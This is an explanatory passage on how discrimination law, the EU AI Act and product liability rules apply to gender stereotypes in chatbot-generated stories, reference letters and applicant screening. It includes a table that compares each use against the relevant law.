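The chatbot that writes Kelly's letter will usually not count as high-risk, because its purpose is to write text for the professor, not to decide who gets a place. A system that ranks applicants partly on their letters would count. A lightly regulated chatbot could therefore introduce the stereotype into a letter that then affects a highly regulated admissions system, whose provider might have tested it carefully for bias in everything except the letters.

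### Why a stereotyped story mostly falls outside

Discrimination law generally requires that someone was treated worse in an area the law covers. A stereotyped story may do representational harm to a large group, but it usually doesn't deny anyone a job, a university place or a service. The AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are interacting with a chatbot and to mark generated content in certain cases, but it doesn't require chatbots to give girls and boys equal roles in stories.

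| Use | Discrimination law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A parent asks for a bedtime story | Usually doesn't apply | No high-risk duties, and the parent isn't a deployer |
| A professor generates a reference letter | May apply if the letter affects an admission or a job, but hard to prove | Chatbot usually not high-risk |
| A university uses software to rank applicants | Applies to the university's decisions | High-risk, with duties for the provider and the university |
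| An employer has a general-purpose chatbot screen résumés | Applies to the employer, and in the US possibly to the software company | High-risk, and the employer may become the provider |

Product liability law doesn't fill this gap. New EU rules that explicitly cover software, including AI, apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They provide compensation for injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for discrimination alone.

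The law has good reason to be cautious here. If every stereotyped character broke the law, courts would have to judge the casting of novels and films as well as chatbot stories, and choose a standard for fair casting, on which researchers disagree. Other laws already cover some extreme or specific cases, including defamation of a real person and, in many countries, incitement to hatred. British advertising rules go further and prohibit gender stereotypes that are likely to cause harm, so a company that publishes a generated advertisement can be held to that standard whatever the length of its prompt.

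The law is less clear when a chatbot serves users differently. If women consistently received less useful answers than men to the same request, a claim of discrimination in services would be more plausible than one about stereotyped characters in a story. The EU's 2004 directive on equal treatment of women and men in goods and services could be relevant, but it excludes education and the content of media and advertising. A court would first have to decide whether a chatbot's reply to one person is a service or media content.
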